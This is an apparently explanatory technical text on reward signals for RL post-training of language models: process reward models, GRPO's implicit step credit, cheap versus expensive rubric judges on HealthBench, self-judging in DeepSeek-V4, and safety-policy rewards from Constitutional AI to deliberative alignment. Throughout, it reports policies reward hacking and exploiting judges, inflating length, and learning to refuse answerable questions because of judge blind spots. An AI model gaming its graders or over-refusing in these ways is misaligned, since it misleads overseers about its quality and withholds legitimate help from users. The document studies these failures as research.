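PRIME rewards individual tokens, so it doesn't need to define a step, but its token rewards may not show where a solution went wrong. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) points out that training fits only the total reward for a complete solution, but PRIME then uses the scores of partial solutions. Many different sets of token rewards can add up to the same total, so a correct total does not guarantee that the individual token rewards are correct.

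The way a method combines step rewards can also lead to reward hacking. If it adds them up, a policy can raise its total by writing more steps that the PRM overrates. Ten steps worth 0.9 each give 9, and twenty give 18, even if the extra ten contribute nothing. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes PURE, which uses the lowest step reward instead of the sum. Adding steps then cannot raise the result, and steps after the worst one don't change it.

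### Cheaper and more accurate step labels

Newer methods reduce the compute needed for labels. According to *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025), SPARE labels intermediate steps automatically using a reference solution. If the labelling model reads the reference alongside the solution being labelled and writes only a short verdict for each step, labelling a batch of the running example would take about 4PT, compared with 72PT for continuations. But SPARE needs a worked solution for each problem, while Math-Shepherd needs only the final answer.

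*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) describes Thinking-Induced Process Supervision (TIPS), which needs only a right-or-wrong label for each solution. TIPS trains a language model to write an analysis of a solution, label each step, and then judge the whole solution. The reward is 1 if the final judgement is right and 0 otherwise, regardless of the step labels. Checking the steps carefully makes the final judgement more likely to be right, so training improves the step labels too.

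Fan and colleagues compared verifiers on ProcessBench, where a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or confirm that there is none. The score balances accuracy on flawed and correct solutions.

| Verifier | Training labels | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion parameters | Math-Shepherd's continuations | 28.9 |
| Same model | PRM800K's human labels | 56.5 |
| Qwen3 Instruct, 4 billion parameters | none | 63.8 |
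| Same model as an implicit PRM | 197,000 outcome labels | 41.5 |
| Same model with TIPS | 3,200 outcome labels | 77.7 |

A version of TIPS that started from a reasoning model scored 85.2. Math-Shepherd's labels scored low partly because they measure whether a step can lead to the right answer, which a wrong step sometimes can. The implicit PRM, which works on the same principle as PRIME's, was also poor at finding errors. PRIME may therefore help for a reason other than locating mistakes precisely, although its PRM has the advantage of training on the policy's latest rollouts.

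TIPS moves some of the compute from labelling to scoring, because its verifier has to write an analysis of every rollout. If a 4-billion-parameter verifier wrote as many tokens as it read, it would add only about 2PT to the running example. But it would have to generate half of those tokens one at a time, which could add around 190 seconds to the 820-second step. TIPS also brought smaller gains on agent tasks, because a final outcome is weaker evidence about each step when the two are only loosely connected. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning model's accuracy at finding an agent's first error rose from 43.7% to 49.1%.

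A proof checker can also judge the steps. *LeanPRM* (2026) translates each step into Lean and labels it by whether Lean accepts it. This standard is precise, but the translation can introduce errors, as it did in JURY-RL. In one case, a step correctly used the fact that x − y divides xᵐ − yᵐ, but it was labelled a mistake because the Lean version referred to the theorem in a form that the installed library did not accept.

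### The step rewards already in GRPO

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, argue that GRPO already provides a form of process reward. When several rollouts in a group begin with identical text, each one contributes to a combined update on the shared tokens.

In the earlier group of eight solutions, the three correct ones each had an advantage of 1.29 and the five wrong ones −0.77. If three of the eight solutions share their first 50 tokens, and two of those three are correct, the average advantage for the shared tokens is (1.29 + 1.29 − 0.77)/3 = 0.60. A process reward model that scored this opening by its success rate of 2/3 would give the same result after normalizing by the group's mean reward and standard deviation, because (0.667 − 0.375)/0.484 is also 0.60. The rollouts that share the opening serve as continuations of it, much like those in VinePPO,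 but require no extra generation.

Sullivan and Koller prove that this holds for any group if the policy is updated once per batch and the loss is averaged over all the tokens in the group. It makes a practical difference only if rollouts share openings. They found that shared openings were common in training runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and groups of 6 and 36 rollouts.

This shows that GRPO gives some step-level credit, but it replaces only part of what a PRM does. Once a rollout diverges from all the others, every later token gets the plain outcome reward. If two rollouts had a 99% chance of matching at each token, they would share about their first 99 tokens on average, or 2.5% of a 4,000-token solution. A mistake halfway through would usually come after the shared text.

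Sullivan and Koller also found that in GRPO, an opening shared by many rollouts influences the update more than one shared by few, which can make the policy less likely to repeat a successful but unusual solution. Their variant, λ-GRPO, corrects this flaw. It scored higher than standard GRPO on reasoning benchmarks and reached its best performance about twice as fast, with almost no added compute.

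## Language models as rubric graders on HealthBench and in DeepSeek-V4

The verifier in TIPS learns to write an analysis of each solution before scoring it. A developer can instead prompt an existing language model to grade outputs without further training. This kind of judge can grade outputs that no program can check, such as medical advice and legal analysis, usually against a rubric of weighted criteria.

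### How much compute a judge adds

A judge performs about two operations per parameter for every token it reads or writes, so grading one rollout takes

operations = 2 × calls × tokens per call × judge's parameters

Suppose a dense 32-billion-parameter judge, which uses all its parameters for every token, grades each rollout in the running example with one call. Each call processes 5,000 tokens, 4,000 from the rollout and 1,000 for the prompt, the rubric and the verdict. Over 1,024 rollouts, the calls take 3.3 × 10¹⁷ operations, or 10PT, which doubles the operations in the step. Four such calls per rollout would add 40PT.

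Most of the compute in those four calls goes to rereading the same rollout. Prefix caching avoids this by storing the judge's intermediate results for the start of a prompt and reusing them for other prompts that start with the same text. If the rollout comes before the criteria, the four calls process 4,000 + 4 × 1,000 = 8,000 tokens and add 16PT.

Judges that compare responses in pairs need more calls than judges that score each response separately. For a group of eight rollouts, separate scoring takes eight calls, while comparing every pair takes 28, and each comparison reads two rollouts. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of comparisons by deriving scores from a double-elimination tournament, which takes 14 or 15 comparisons for eight rollouts.

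| Judge in the running example | Tokens processed per rollout | Added to a 10PT step | Judge's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 32 billion parameters, one call | 5,000 | 10PT | 64 GB |
| Same judge, four calls without caching | 20,000 | 40PT | 64 GB |
| Same judge, four calls with the rollout cached | 8,000 | 16PT | 64 GB |
| Same judge, all pairs in groups of eight | 31,500 | 63PT | 64 GB |
| Same judge, tournament in groups of eight | about 16,000 | about 32PT | 64 GB |
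| 26 billion parameters, about 4 billion used per token, one call | 5,000 | 1.25PT | 52 GB |

The last row describes a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. This saves a lot of compute but little memory.

Grading several criteria in one call also saves compute. *RubricEM* (2026) describes a research agent whose judge scores every stage of a rollout in a single call. A batch of 32 questions with eight rollouts each needs 32 calls to write the rubrics and 256 to score the rollouts. By the paper's estimate, this cuts judge fees by 60–70% compared with an earlier system that resent the long rollout for every rubric.

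When the rubric depends only on the prompt, all the rollouts in a group can share it. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, trained one 4-billion-parameter model to write such rubrics and another, the judge, to apply them. The judge can run Python programs to verify mechanical requirements such as word limits, so it does not have to count words by reading. It ran programs in 59% of the gradings it learned from.

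A judge can also grade without writing any text. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a judge that writes its verdicts with a probe on a small language model. During training, the written verdicts took 84,662 seconds of judge time and the probe took 8,046, about a tenth as much. These totals include calls that may have run in parallel, so the difference in waiting time was probably smaller.

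### Rubric scoring in the HealthBench experiments

In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) tested whether an expensive judge produces a better policy. Most of their experiments used HealthBench, a set of health conversations from OpenAI, each with its own rubric. They also used finance and law tasks from PRBench, whose rubrics come from experts in those fields.

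For each criterion, the judge decides only whether the response meets it. The reward on HealthBench is then

reward = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total of the positive weights)

Criteria with negative weights describe mistakes. Suppose a rubric gives 7 points for telling the user to seek urgent care, 5 for asking how long the symptoms have lasted and 3 for using plain language, and subtracts 6 for recommending an unsafe dose. A response that recommends urgent care in plain language but gives an unsafe dose scores (7 + 3 − 6)/15 = 0.27. A perfect response scores 1, and a response with enough mistakes scores below zero.

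Plesner and colleagues screened 52 models and chose 12 to use as judges in training. They used GRPO to train Qwen3 policies with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each step used eight responses to each of 120 prompts, or 960 rollouts, which is nearly as many as in the running example. Responses could be up to 5,000 tokens long, and the HealthBench runs lasted about 100 steps.

Three more expensive models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, graded the finished policies as reference judges, and the team measured how often the cheaper judges agreed with them. The reference judges checked one criterion per call with a medium amount of reasoning, while the training judges checked up to three with little reasoning.

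### What grading cost

The table shows the cost of grading HealthBench responses, with one response per task. The last column is the measured cost multiplied by 96,000, the number of rollouts in a 100-step run.

| Judge | Calls per task | Tokens per task | Cost per 1,000 tasks | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.6 | 21,321 | $133.20 | $12,800 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.6 | 17,093 | $99.70 | $9,600 |
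| Gemma 4 31B | 4.3 | 5,498 | $0.77 | $74 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 4.3 | 5,514 | $0.45 | $43 |
| GPT oss 20B | 4.3 | 6,157 | $0.08 | $8 |

Claude Opus 4.6 cost 296 times as much as Gemma 4 26B but processed only 3.9 times as many tokens, so most of the difference came from the price per token. Changing the grading settings affects the cost less. During screening, when both models graded three criteria per call with little reasoning, Opus still cost about 80 times as much as Gemma. With these cheaper settings, Opus's verdicts matched those from its more careful grading 95.5% of the time.

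At the prices in the table, grading the running example's rollouts for 1,000 steps would cost about $136,000 with Opus and $460 with Gemma 4 26B. Both actual costs would be higher, because the running example's rollouts are longer than the responses in this test, where Gemma processed fewer than 1,300 tokens per call, including the conversation and the criteria.

Some judges cost more because they generate more tokens. In the screening, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model generated about 590,000 tokens to grade a set of responses, while Gemma 4 31B generated 3,300 to grade the same set. The Qwen model took six times as long per task and cost 26 times as much, and its grades agreed with Opus's slightly less often.

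A developer can also run the judge on rented or owned GPUs. Gemma 4 26B took about 0.51 H100-seconds per rollout, or 14 H100-hours for a full run. Processing 5,514 tokens with about 4 billion parameters per token takes 4.4 × 10¹³ operations, which a GPU sustaining 400 trillion operations a second would finish in 0.11 seconds. Grading takes longer than that because, like generation, it does not keep the GPU fully busy.

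Fourteen GPU-hours would cost little compared with using Opus, but it is a lot of compute compared with the rest of the run. Training the 8-billion-parameter policy took about 24 GPU-hours, so judging would increase the total by more than half. For the 1.7-billion-parameter policy, which took about 12 GPU-hours, judging would more than double the total.

### How well the cheap judges trained a policy

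Gemma 4 26B gave the best overall results for its price. Plesner and colleagues compared the policies trained with each judge across the three subjects, on hard and mixed tasks, using each reference judge as the grader. Policies trained with Gemma 4 26B scored on average 0.010 below the best policy in each comparison, on a scale where 1 is a perfect response, and achieved 95% of the available improvement over the untrained policy. Grading with Gemma cost an estimated 98.8% less than grading with the reference judges.

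The team also tried a rule that picked the least expensive judge with at least 80% agreement, usually GPT oss 20B. This raised the saving slightly, to 99.7%, but the average quality gap grew to 0.027. On the mixed HealthBench tasks the gap was 0.062, and the policy achieved less than half of the available improvement. Gemma 4 26B would have cost only about $35 more per run, so the saving did not justify the lost quality on those tasks.

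The next table shows policy scores on the hard HealthBench tasks. Agreement is the share of criteria on which a judge gave the same verdict as a reference judge, averaged over the three reference judges.

| Training judge | Agreement | 8-billion policy | 4-billion policy | 1.7-billion policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 85% | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| GPT oss 20B | 81% | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
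| Gemma 4 26B | 79% | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Grok 4.20 | 78% | 0.32 | – | – |
| Qwen3 8B | 77% | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 65% | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| LFM2 24B | 52% | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| None (before RL) | – | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

Very weak judges harmed training. LFM2 24B agreed with the reference judges about half the time, and both smaller policies trained with it ended up worse than before RL. The 1.7-billion-parameter policy collapsed, with its average response shrinking from 808 tokens at step 9 to about one token by step 49.

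Qwen3 8B failed as a judge in a way that its agreement score did not predict. When it graded the 8-billion-parameter policy, which started from the same model, the policy's score fell from 0.16 to 0.08. The two smaller policies also got worse with this judge, so a model grading itself cannot alone explain the failure. Plesner and colleagues could not identify the cause. During screening, Qwen3 8B failed to return a verdict on 8% of criteria even after three attempts, which may have contributed.

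Among the other judges, agreement with the reference judges only roughly predicted how well the trained policies scored. Qwen3 Next 80B agreed with the reference judges 16 percentage points less often than GPT oss 20B, but the 8-billion-parameter policies trained with the two judges scored about the same. One reason is that GRPO compares responses to the same prompt. If a judge wrongly gives all eight responses credit for a 5-point criterion, every reward rises by the same amount and the advantages don't change, but each of the eight errors lowers the agreement rate. The agreement rate also treats all criteria as equally important, although their weights differ.

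Liu and Wang found a similar mismatch with a different test, which measured how often reward models preferred the same response as people or other evaluators. Training with the most accurate of the pairwise rubric models they compared produced a policy whose responses included claims that it had followed its instructions, but it scored below the starting policy on IFEval, which tests instruction following. A developer choosing a judge therefore learns more from a short training run than from agreement rates alone.

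### What the experiments cannot show about expensive judges

Plesner and colleagues never trained a policy with a reference judge because the grading would have cost too much. The 98.8% saving therefore compares Gemma's cost with that of a hypothetical training run. The 0.010 gap is the distance from the best policy trained with one of the cheaper judges. A policy trained with Claude Opus 4.6 might have been much better or no better.

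The closest substitute is Grok 4.20, which cost about ten times as much as Gemma 4 26B in screening. The policy trained with Grok as the judge scored 0.32 on hard tasks and 0.46 on mixed tasks, compared with 0.34 and 0.45 for Gemma's. Paying more made little difference here, but Grok agreed with the reference judges no more often than Gemma did, so the comparison cannot show what a more accurate judge would achieve.

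*Judging the Judges* (2026) compared a more expensive judge with cheaper ones. A HealthBench policy trained with GPT-4o as the judge scored 33.5%, and one trained with the much cheaper GPT-4o-mini scored 33.9%. Averaging the rewards from GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, and dropping responses on which they disagreed, raised the score to 36.4%. Judging 6,400 rollouts cost $18.42 with GPT-4o and $4.46 with the two cheaper judges combined. These results support using cheap judges, but GPT-4o is far behind the best current models.

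The saving and the gap reported for Gemma 4 26B are also somewhat optimistic because the team chose that judge after seeing which policies did best. A developer with a new task would not know in advance which judge would work best. The team also did not repeat each run with different random seeds, so differences of one or two points could be chance.

The reference judges can be wrong too. All three gave the same verdict on only 81.5% of 454 criteria, and pairs agreed 84–91% of the time. Two human experts checked 50 of Opus's verdicts and found no errors, though that is a small sample.

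Training may also have encouraged longer answers rather than better ones. On PRBench, average response length rose from about 2,000 tokens to 4,900, near the 5,000-token limit. By the end of training, the limit cut off between 35% and 96% of responses, depending on the run. Plesner and colleagues did not test whether the extra text was useful or whether the policies were exploiting the judges. Grading also takes more compute as answers get longer during a run.

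### Waiting for the judge

An inexpensive judge can still slow training. In the timing comparison of reward sources on a 3-billion-parameter policy, waiting for GPT-4o-mini made each step only 6% longer, but the delay can be much greater when the judge is large, runs on the developer's own GPUs or answers several questions about each rollout.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy to diagnose disease from pathology cases. A 32-billion-parameter judge graded every output twice, once for the diagnoses and once for the further examinations that the policy requested. The run took about 40 hours on eight H100s, compared with about 28 hours in a trial without the examination grading. That grading therefore took about 30% of the time, but it could change the reward by only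 0.1. A correct diagnosis was worth up to 1.

The hardware setup made the delay worse. Hua and colleagues could not fit the judge into their software's system for sharing GPUs, so they reserved four GPUs for the judge and four for training. The developer pays for both groups even when one is waiting for the other. Replacing the judge with a 7-billion-parameter model nearly halved the judging cost, less than the reduction of almost 80% expected from the operation count. But the smaller judge made serious counting errors and wrong judgements, so they kept the larger one.

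Training time can understate the compute a judge adds, even when only one GPU is reserved for it. *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* reports a 2026 experiment in which adding a judge increased training time from 8.8 hours to 11.7, or by 33%. The run with the judge also used five GPUs instead of four, so total GPU-hours rose from 35 to 59, or by 66%.

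Judging can overlap with generation if the judge starts on rollouts as they finish. Wang and colleagues timed this while training a generative reward model, a language model that writes a critique of two responses and picks the better one. When an example had a human critique, GPT-5-mini compared the model's critique with it, and the result formed part of the reward. For other examples, a second network that had learned to predict GPT-5-mini's comparisons supplied this part of the reward. The second network kept training during the run.

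In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) began judging rollouts before they ended. Their policies operated a computer by looking at screenshots and clicking or typing. The policy's GPUs sit idle while the computer carries out an action, and a 9-billion-parameter judge uses this time to write short notes on what each earlier action did. When the rollout ends, the judge reads the notes, looks again at any screenshots it needs and gives a score.

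| Experiment | Without a judge | Judging after the rollouts | Overlapped judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 7-billion policy, one step | 156 s | 289 s | 196 s |
| Wang and colleagues, 32-billion policy, one step | 655 s | 874 s | 766 s |
| Wan and colleagues, one round of interaction | about 40 s | 58.5 s | 48.8 s |

The SeekJudge figure without a judge is the total minus the measured overhead. Overlapping cut that overhead by 57%, from 18.3 to 7.9 seconds. Most of the overhead was time spent waiting for the judge. The reduction was largest for web browsing, where overhead fell from 24.1 to 8.1 seconds, and smallest for operating-system tasks, where it fell from 10.2 to 6.2 seconds.

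In Wang and colleagues' timings for the 32-billion-parameter policy, generation took 376 seconds, and grading with GPT-5-mini took another 113 seconds when it ran afterwards. When the two overlapped, grading finished only 5 seconds after generation. Nearly all of the remaining 111-second increase came from running and updating the second network, which could not start until the critiques were graded. For the 7-billion-parameter policy, generation took only 95 seconds, so grading continued for 20 seconds afterwards.

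Long rollouts thus make it easier to overlap grading with generation when the judge runs on separate hardware. In the running example, generation takes about 380 seconds on eight A100s, which leaves plenty of time for most graders to score the rollouts that finish early. The last rollout must still be graded after generation ends, and overlapping does not reduce the judge's operations or fees.

Some projects rewrite the rubric during training, which requires extra calls. *EvoRubrics* (2026) quadrupled the number of judge calls but made training only 78% longer, mainly because many calls ran in parallel. In *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026), each step took about 1.8 times as long as with fixed rubrics. But the policy reached a higher score in 250 steps than the fixed-rubric policy did in 500, so it needed 10% less time overall.

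A good judge model can be worth the extra time it takes, even when a program could check the work. Wan and colleagues trained two policies on three types of computer task, using either SeekJudge or the tasks' own checking rules as the reward. On new tasks, the policies trained with SeekJudge succeeded 3.3 percentage points more often on average, even though the checking rules decided what counted as success. The policies trained with the rules did better on the training tasks, which suggests that they had partly learned to satisfy the rules in those particular cases.

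### DeepSeek-V4 as its own judge

DeepSeek trained V4 without a separate judge model. For R1, it had trained reward models as large as the policy to score helpfulness and safety. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, it no longer uses reward models that output a single number. Programs still check tasks that are easy to verify, with agents' tests running on the DSec sandbox platform. For other tasks, DeepSeek writes rubrics and has the policy grade its own rollouts against them. RL also trains the policy as a judge, so its grading improves along with its answers.

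Self-judging saves the memory that a separate judge would need. The largest version, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion for each token. A separate judge of that size would need 3.2 terabytes for 16-bit weights. DeepSeek stores most of the weights in 4 bits during generation, but a second copy would still take at least 0.8 terabytes, the full memory of ten 80 GB GPUs. In the running example, self-judging would save 64 GB compared with a separate 32-billion-parameter judge, or 16 GB compared with a separate reward model the size of the policy.

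It also simplifies scheduling because the same servers can generate rollouts and grade them, so no GPUs have to be set aside for judging, unlike in Hua and colleagues' run. DeepSeek reports that this approach needs only a small set of varied human annotations, whereas an ordinary reward model needs many.

The policy still has to process every token it judges. In the running example, reading 5,000 tokens per rollout takes 2.5PT, slightly more than the 2PT for a reward model of the same size. Writing a 1,000-token analysis of each rollout would raise this to 3PT. The writing would affect time more than operations, adding about 95 seconds to the 820-second step at the speed of ordinary generation.

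Training the policy to judge adds more compute, because each judgement used for training is also a rollout with its own reward and update. If the developer trained on all 1,024 judgements, at 6,000 tokens each, the old log-probabilities and the update would take another 12PT, more than the 10PT for the whole step without a judge. Training on one judgement in eight would take 1.5PT. DeepSeek's approach saves memory and human labels, but whether it saves compute depends on how many tokens the judge generates and how many of its judgements the developer trains on.

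In principle, self-judging could avoid most of the reading, because while generating a rollout, the policy already computes and stores the intermediate results that a judge would need. If the grading instructions came after the rollout, the same network could continue from its stored results and process only the last 1,000 tokens, which would take 0.5PT. DeepSeek-V4 does this for small tasks in its chatbot, such as writing a title for a conversation. For judging, the stored results would have to stay in memory until grading began, and the judge would process the policy's conversation in its original form rather than as a text to be graded.

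A policy that keeps learning to judge its latest outputs may avoid the loss of accuracy that forces developers to retrain ordinary reward models. But its grading standard also changes during training, so a rising average reward could mean better answers or more lenient grading. GRPO partly removes this problem because it compares only responses graded by the same version of the judge. The developer still needs an outside test to know whether the policy is improving.

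### Errors that the policy and judge share

The main risk of self-judging is that the policy may approve its own mistakes. Suppose six of its eight responses recommend the wrong dose of a medicine. If the policy also grades that dose as correct, it will mark down the two correct responses, and training will make the mistake more common. If all eight responses recommend the wrong dose, they get the same credit and training does not correct the mistake.

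A specific rubric reduces this danger. If a criterion states the correct dose, the judge only has to check the response against it. With a vague criterion such as "gives accurate medical advice", the judge has to rely on its own medical knowledge. A judge applying a safety policy with broad rules has the same problem. A developer who saves money on human labels may therefore have to spend some of it on better rubrics.

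*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) found that consistent judging errors spread to the trained model more than random ones. When a judge regularly rejected a certain kind of correct answer, the model learned to refuse questions of that kind, even when it knew the answer. Random errors are less harmful because they tend to cancel out over many rollouts. Agreement with a reference judge measures how many errors a judge makes but not whether they follow a pattern, which may help explain why judges with quite low agreement trained good policies on HealthBench.

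Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. In *Judging the Judges*, two judges did better than one, but *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* found that a group of judges preserves the errors its members share. Choosing a judge from another company may not prevent shared errors. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), Qwen3 policies learned to win approval from judges that had no reference answers. The pass rate rose while the policies' accuracy on school mathematics stayed flat, and judges from other model families made the same errors.

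A policy can also exploit a separate judge. Hua and colleagues' policy learned to add rare diseases to every list of possible diagnoses and to use descriptions vague enough to match many diseases. Their 32-billion-parameter judge accepted these answers until the researchers added a penalty and gave the judge examples of related but wrong diagnoses. These changes required no extra judge calls, but someone had to notice the problem first.

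A developer can look for such problems by having a stronger outside judge grade a small sample of rollouts. At the HealthBench price, using Claude Opus 4.6 to grade 1% of the running example's rollouts over 1,000 steps would cost about $1,400, or somewhat more for longer responses. A person can start by reading the rollouts on which the two judges disagree, but should also read some on which they agree, because both judges may make the same errors.

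## Written safety policies in the reward, from Constitutional AI to deliberative alignment

A HealthBench rubric covers one conversation, but a safety policy has to cover every request a model might receive, so it can be very long. A developer can have a language model judge apply the policy to sample outputs before RL and train a preference model (another name for a reward model) on its verdicts, or have the judge read the policy during RL and grade every rollout against it. Anthropic's Constitutional AI took the first approach in 2022, and OpenAI's deliberative alignment took the second in 2024. Google and OpenAI also published designs that fall between the two. All four methods are no longer current, but developers still have to choose between running the judge once before RL and running it at every RL step.

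### Constitutional AI applies the principles before RL

In *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic trained models of up to 52 billion parameters to be harmless without human labels of harm. The constitution was a set of 16 short principles. One was to choose the response that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give.

Training in Constitutional AI began with a supervised stage, in which a model criticised and revised its own answers to harmful prompts and a second model learned from the revisions. The second model then wrote two responses to each of 182,831 harmful prompts. A feedback model was given each pair with one randomly chosen principle, and it assigned each response a probability of being the better one. These probabilities served as labels for training a preference model, together with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness,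 and the preference model scored the rollouts during RL.

The feedback model read only one principle at a time and normally wrote no explanation, so a label took little more compute than scoring the two responses with a reward model of the same size. A live judge of that size, reading such short principles, would not have used much more compute than the preference model. Bai and colleagues wanted to avoid collecting new human labels when they changed the training objective, rather than to save compute, and their method left the rest of the usual training process unchanged.

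The resulting models almost never gave evasive answers, and crowdworkers rated them more harmless than models trained on human labels of harm. But too much training caused the over-optimisation seen with other learned reward models, and some responses became overly harsh or full of stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

### Direct RLAIF removes the preference model

RL from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces human comparisons with a model's. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) tested it at Google with and without a preference model. In the direct version, which has no preference model, a judge rates each rollout from 1 to 10 during RL. The score is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each, so a judge that splits its probability equally between 7 and 8 produces a score of 7.5. Scoring a rollout this way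 needs only one forward pass through the judge.

The table shows how often people preferred each policy's summaries to those of the supervised model it started from.

| Source of the reward | Preferred to the starting model |
|---|---|
| Preference model trained on human labels | 73% |
| Preference model trained on labels from a much larger model | 71% |
| Preference model trained on labels from a model the size of the policy | 68% |
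| Direct ratings from a judge the size of the policy | 74% |

When people compared the last two policies directly, they preferred the one trained with the live judge 60% of the time. Lee, Phatale and colleagues suggest this is because training a preference model on the judge's labels may lose information, and because the preference model becomes less reliable as the policy's outputs change.

A live judge of this kind takes little extra compute. In the running example, an 8-billion-parameter judge that reads 500 tokens of prompt and instructions with each rollout adds 2.25PT, compared with 2PT for a preference model of the same size.

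A larger labeller is more accurate, but calling it at every step takes a lot of compute. The largest model that Lee, Phatale and colleagues tested agreed with human preferences about summaries 78.0% of the time, compared with 62.7% for the smallest. They could use the largest model for labelling because it ran only once, and they used the smallest as the live judge to save compute. The policy trained with the small live judge did about as well as the one trained with a preference model based on the large model's labels, though they did not compare the two policies head to head.

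The direct version was tested only on summarisation and helpful dialogue. For harmlessness, RL against a preference model trained on AI labels produced harmless responses 88% of the time, compared with 76% when the labels came from humans and 64% for the starting model.

### Rule-based rewards split the policy into questions

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe a method from OpenAI that handles more detailed policies. Their example policy sorts requests into categories and specifies whether the model should comply, refuse briefly or decline with empathy. They turned it into statements that are either true or false of a response, such as that it contains a short apology or criticises the user. A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true, and the total reward is

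reward = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

Each φ is one of these probabilities or a combination of several, such as the probability that a refusal has all the desired features and none of the undesired ones. There are 18 to 23 of these terms, depending on the required type of response. An ordinary reward model supplies the helpfulness score. A laptop can fit the weights w in a few minutes, and the team needed only 518 human-labelled responses to tune the grader's prompts.

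The grader takes the most compute because each statement has its own prompt. Five of the terms are combinations, which leaves 13 to 18 statements. In the running example, prompting a 32-billion-parameter grader 15 times per rollout would add 150PT, or 38PT with the rollout cached.

A smaller grader would use less compute, but it judged the statements less accurately. Accuracy was 94% with a grader comparable in size to GPT-4, 75% with the next size down and 44% with the smallest. Policies trained with smaller graders were about as safe, but they refused more harmless requests.

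The next table gives the results from human evaluators. F1 is the harmonic mean of the other two columns.

| Training data and reward | Responses without disallowed content | Harmless requests answered | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

Rule-based rewards gave the best balance between preventing harm and answering harmless requests, but the policy trained on human safety labels was the safest. A developer who puts much more weight on preventing harm might still prefer that policy.

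### Deliberative alignment gives the judge the policy text

*Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how OpenAI trained its o-series reasoning models to apply its safety policies. OpenAI first trained a model to be helpful, with no safety data. It then gave a reasoning model safety-related prompts with the relevant policy text, and collected reasoning and answers that referred to the policy. A judge with access to the policy filtered these examples. OpenAI removed the policy text from the prompts before training on them, so the model had to learn the policy and recall it. During RL, the same judge scored the model's outputs using the policy text.

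Constitutional AI uses its principles only to produce labels and revisions. Deliberative alignment also teaches the model the text of the policy, and it needs no human-written or human-labelled answers.

OpenAI reports that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless requests. These results cannot show how much the live judge contributed, because o1 also reasons before answering and learned the policy in supervised training.

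### When a preference model repays its preparation

Suppose the running example uses a dense 32-billion-parameter judge and a 10,000-token safety policy. For each rollout, the judge processes the safety policy, the 4,000-token rollout and another 1,000 tokens for the user's prompt, the instructions and the verdict. By the formula from the previous section, these 15,000 tokens add 30PT per step. With prefix caching, the judge processes the safety policy only once, leaving 5,000 new tokens per rollout, which add 10PT. An 8-billion-parameter preference model, which does not read the safety policy, adds only 2PT.

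Before RL, however, the judge has to label the preference model's training data. Suppose it compares 100,000 pairs of rollouts. Each comparison takes 19,000 tokens, or 9,000 if the policy text is cached. Labelling then takes 3,711PT without caching and 1,758PT with it. One training pass over the pairs takes another 1,172PT. The number of steps needed to repay this is

steps = (labelling + training) / (live judge per step − preference model per step)

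This gives (3,711 + 1,172)/(30 − 2) = 174 steps without caching and (1,758 + 1,172)/(10 − 2) = 366 steps with it. Caching reduces the cost of the labels, but it reduces the cost of the live judge by a larger proportion.

| Setup | Live judge per step | Preparing the preference model | Steps to repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No caching | 30PT | 4,883PT | 174 |
| Policy text cached | 10PT | 2,930PT | 366 |
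| Cached, with each pair labelled in both orders | 10PT | 4,688PT | 586 |
| 35,000-token policy, no caching | 80PT | 9,766PT | 125 |
| 35,000-token policy, cached | 10PT | 2,930PT | 366 |

Models can favour a response because of its position in the prompt, so Lee, Phatale and colleagues labelled every pair twice, once in each order.

The calculation assumes that the judge makes one call per rollout, that the preference model trains on each pair once, and that the pairs already exist. Generating the pairs with the policy would take about 391PT, which raises the two main results to 188 and 415 steps. A judge that writes another 2,000 tokens of reasoning per rollout would add 4PT to every step, and proportionally more waiting time. The counts again leave out the part of attention that grows with text length. Caching does not remove it, because every new token still attends to the cached safety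 policy.

The steps don't all have to come from one run. Even with the policy text cached, ten trial runs of 100 steps each would recover the compute used to build the preference model, provided they all used the same policy text and similar starting models. A single 300-step run with caching would not. Halving the number of pairs would halve the number of steps needed.

### What a developer gives up by training a preference model

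A preference model can become outdated in two ways. The policy being trained may start to write outputs unlike those in the comparisons, as happened with the reward models in earlier sections, or the developer may revise the safety policy, which makes some of the labels wrong. After a revision, a live judge can use the new text at the next step, but a preference model has to be retrained after the judge relabels the affected pairs.

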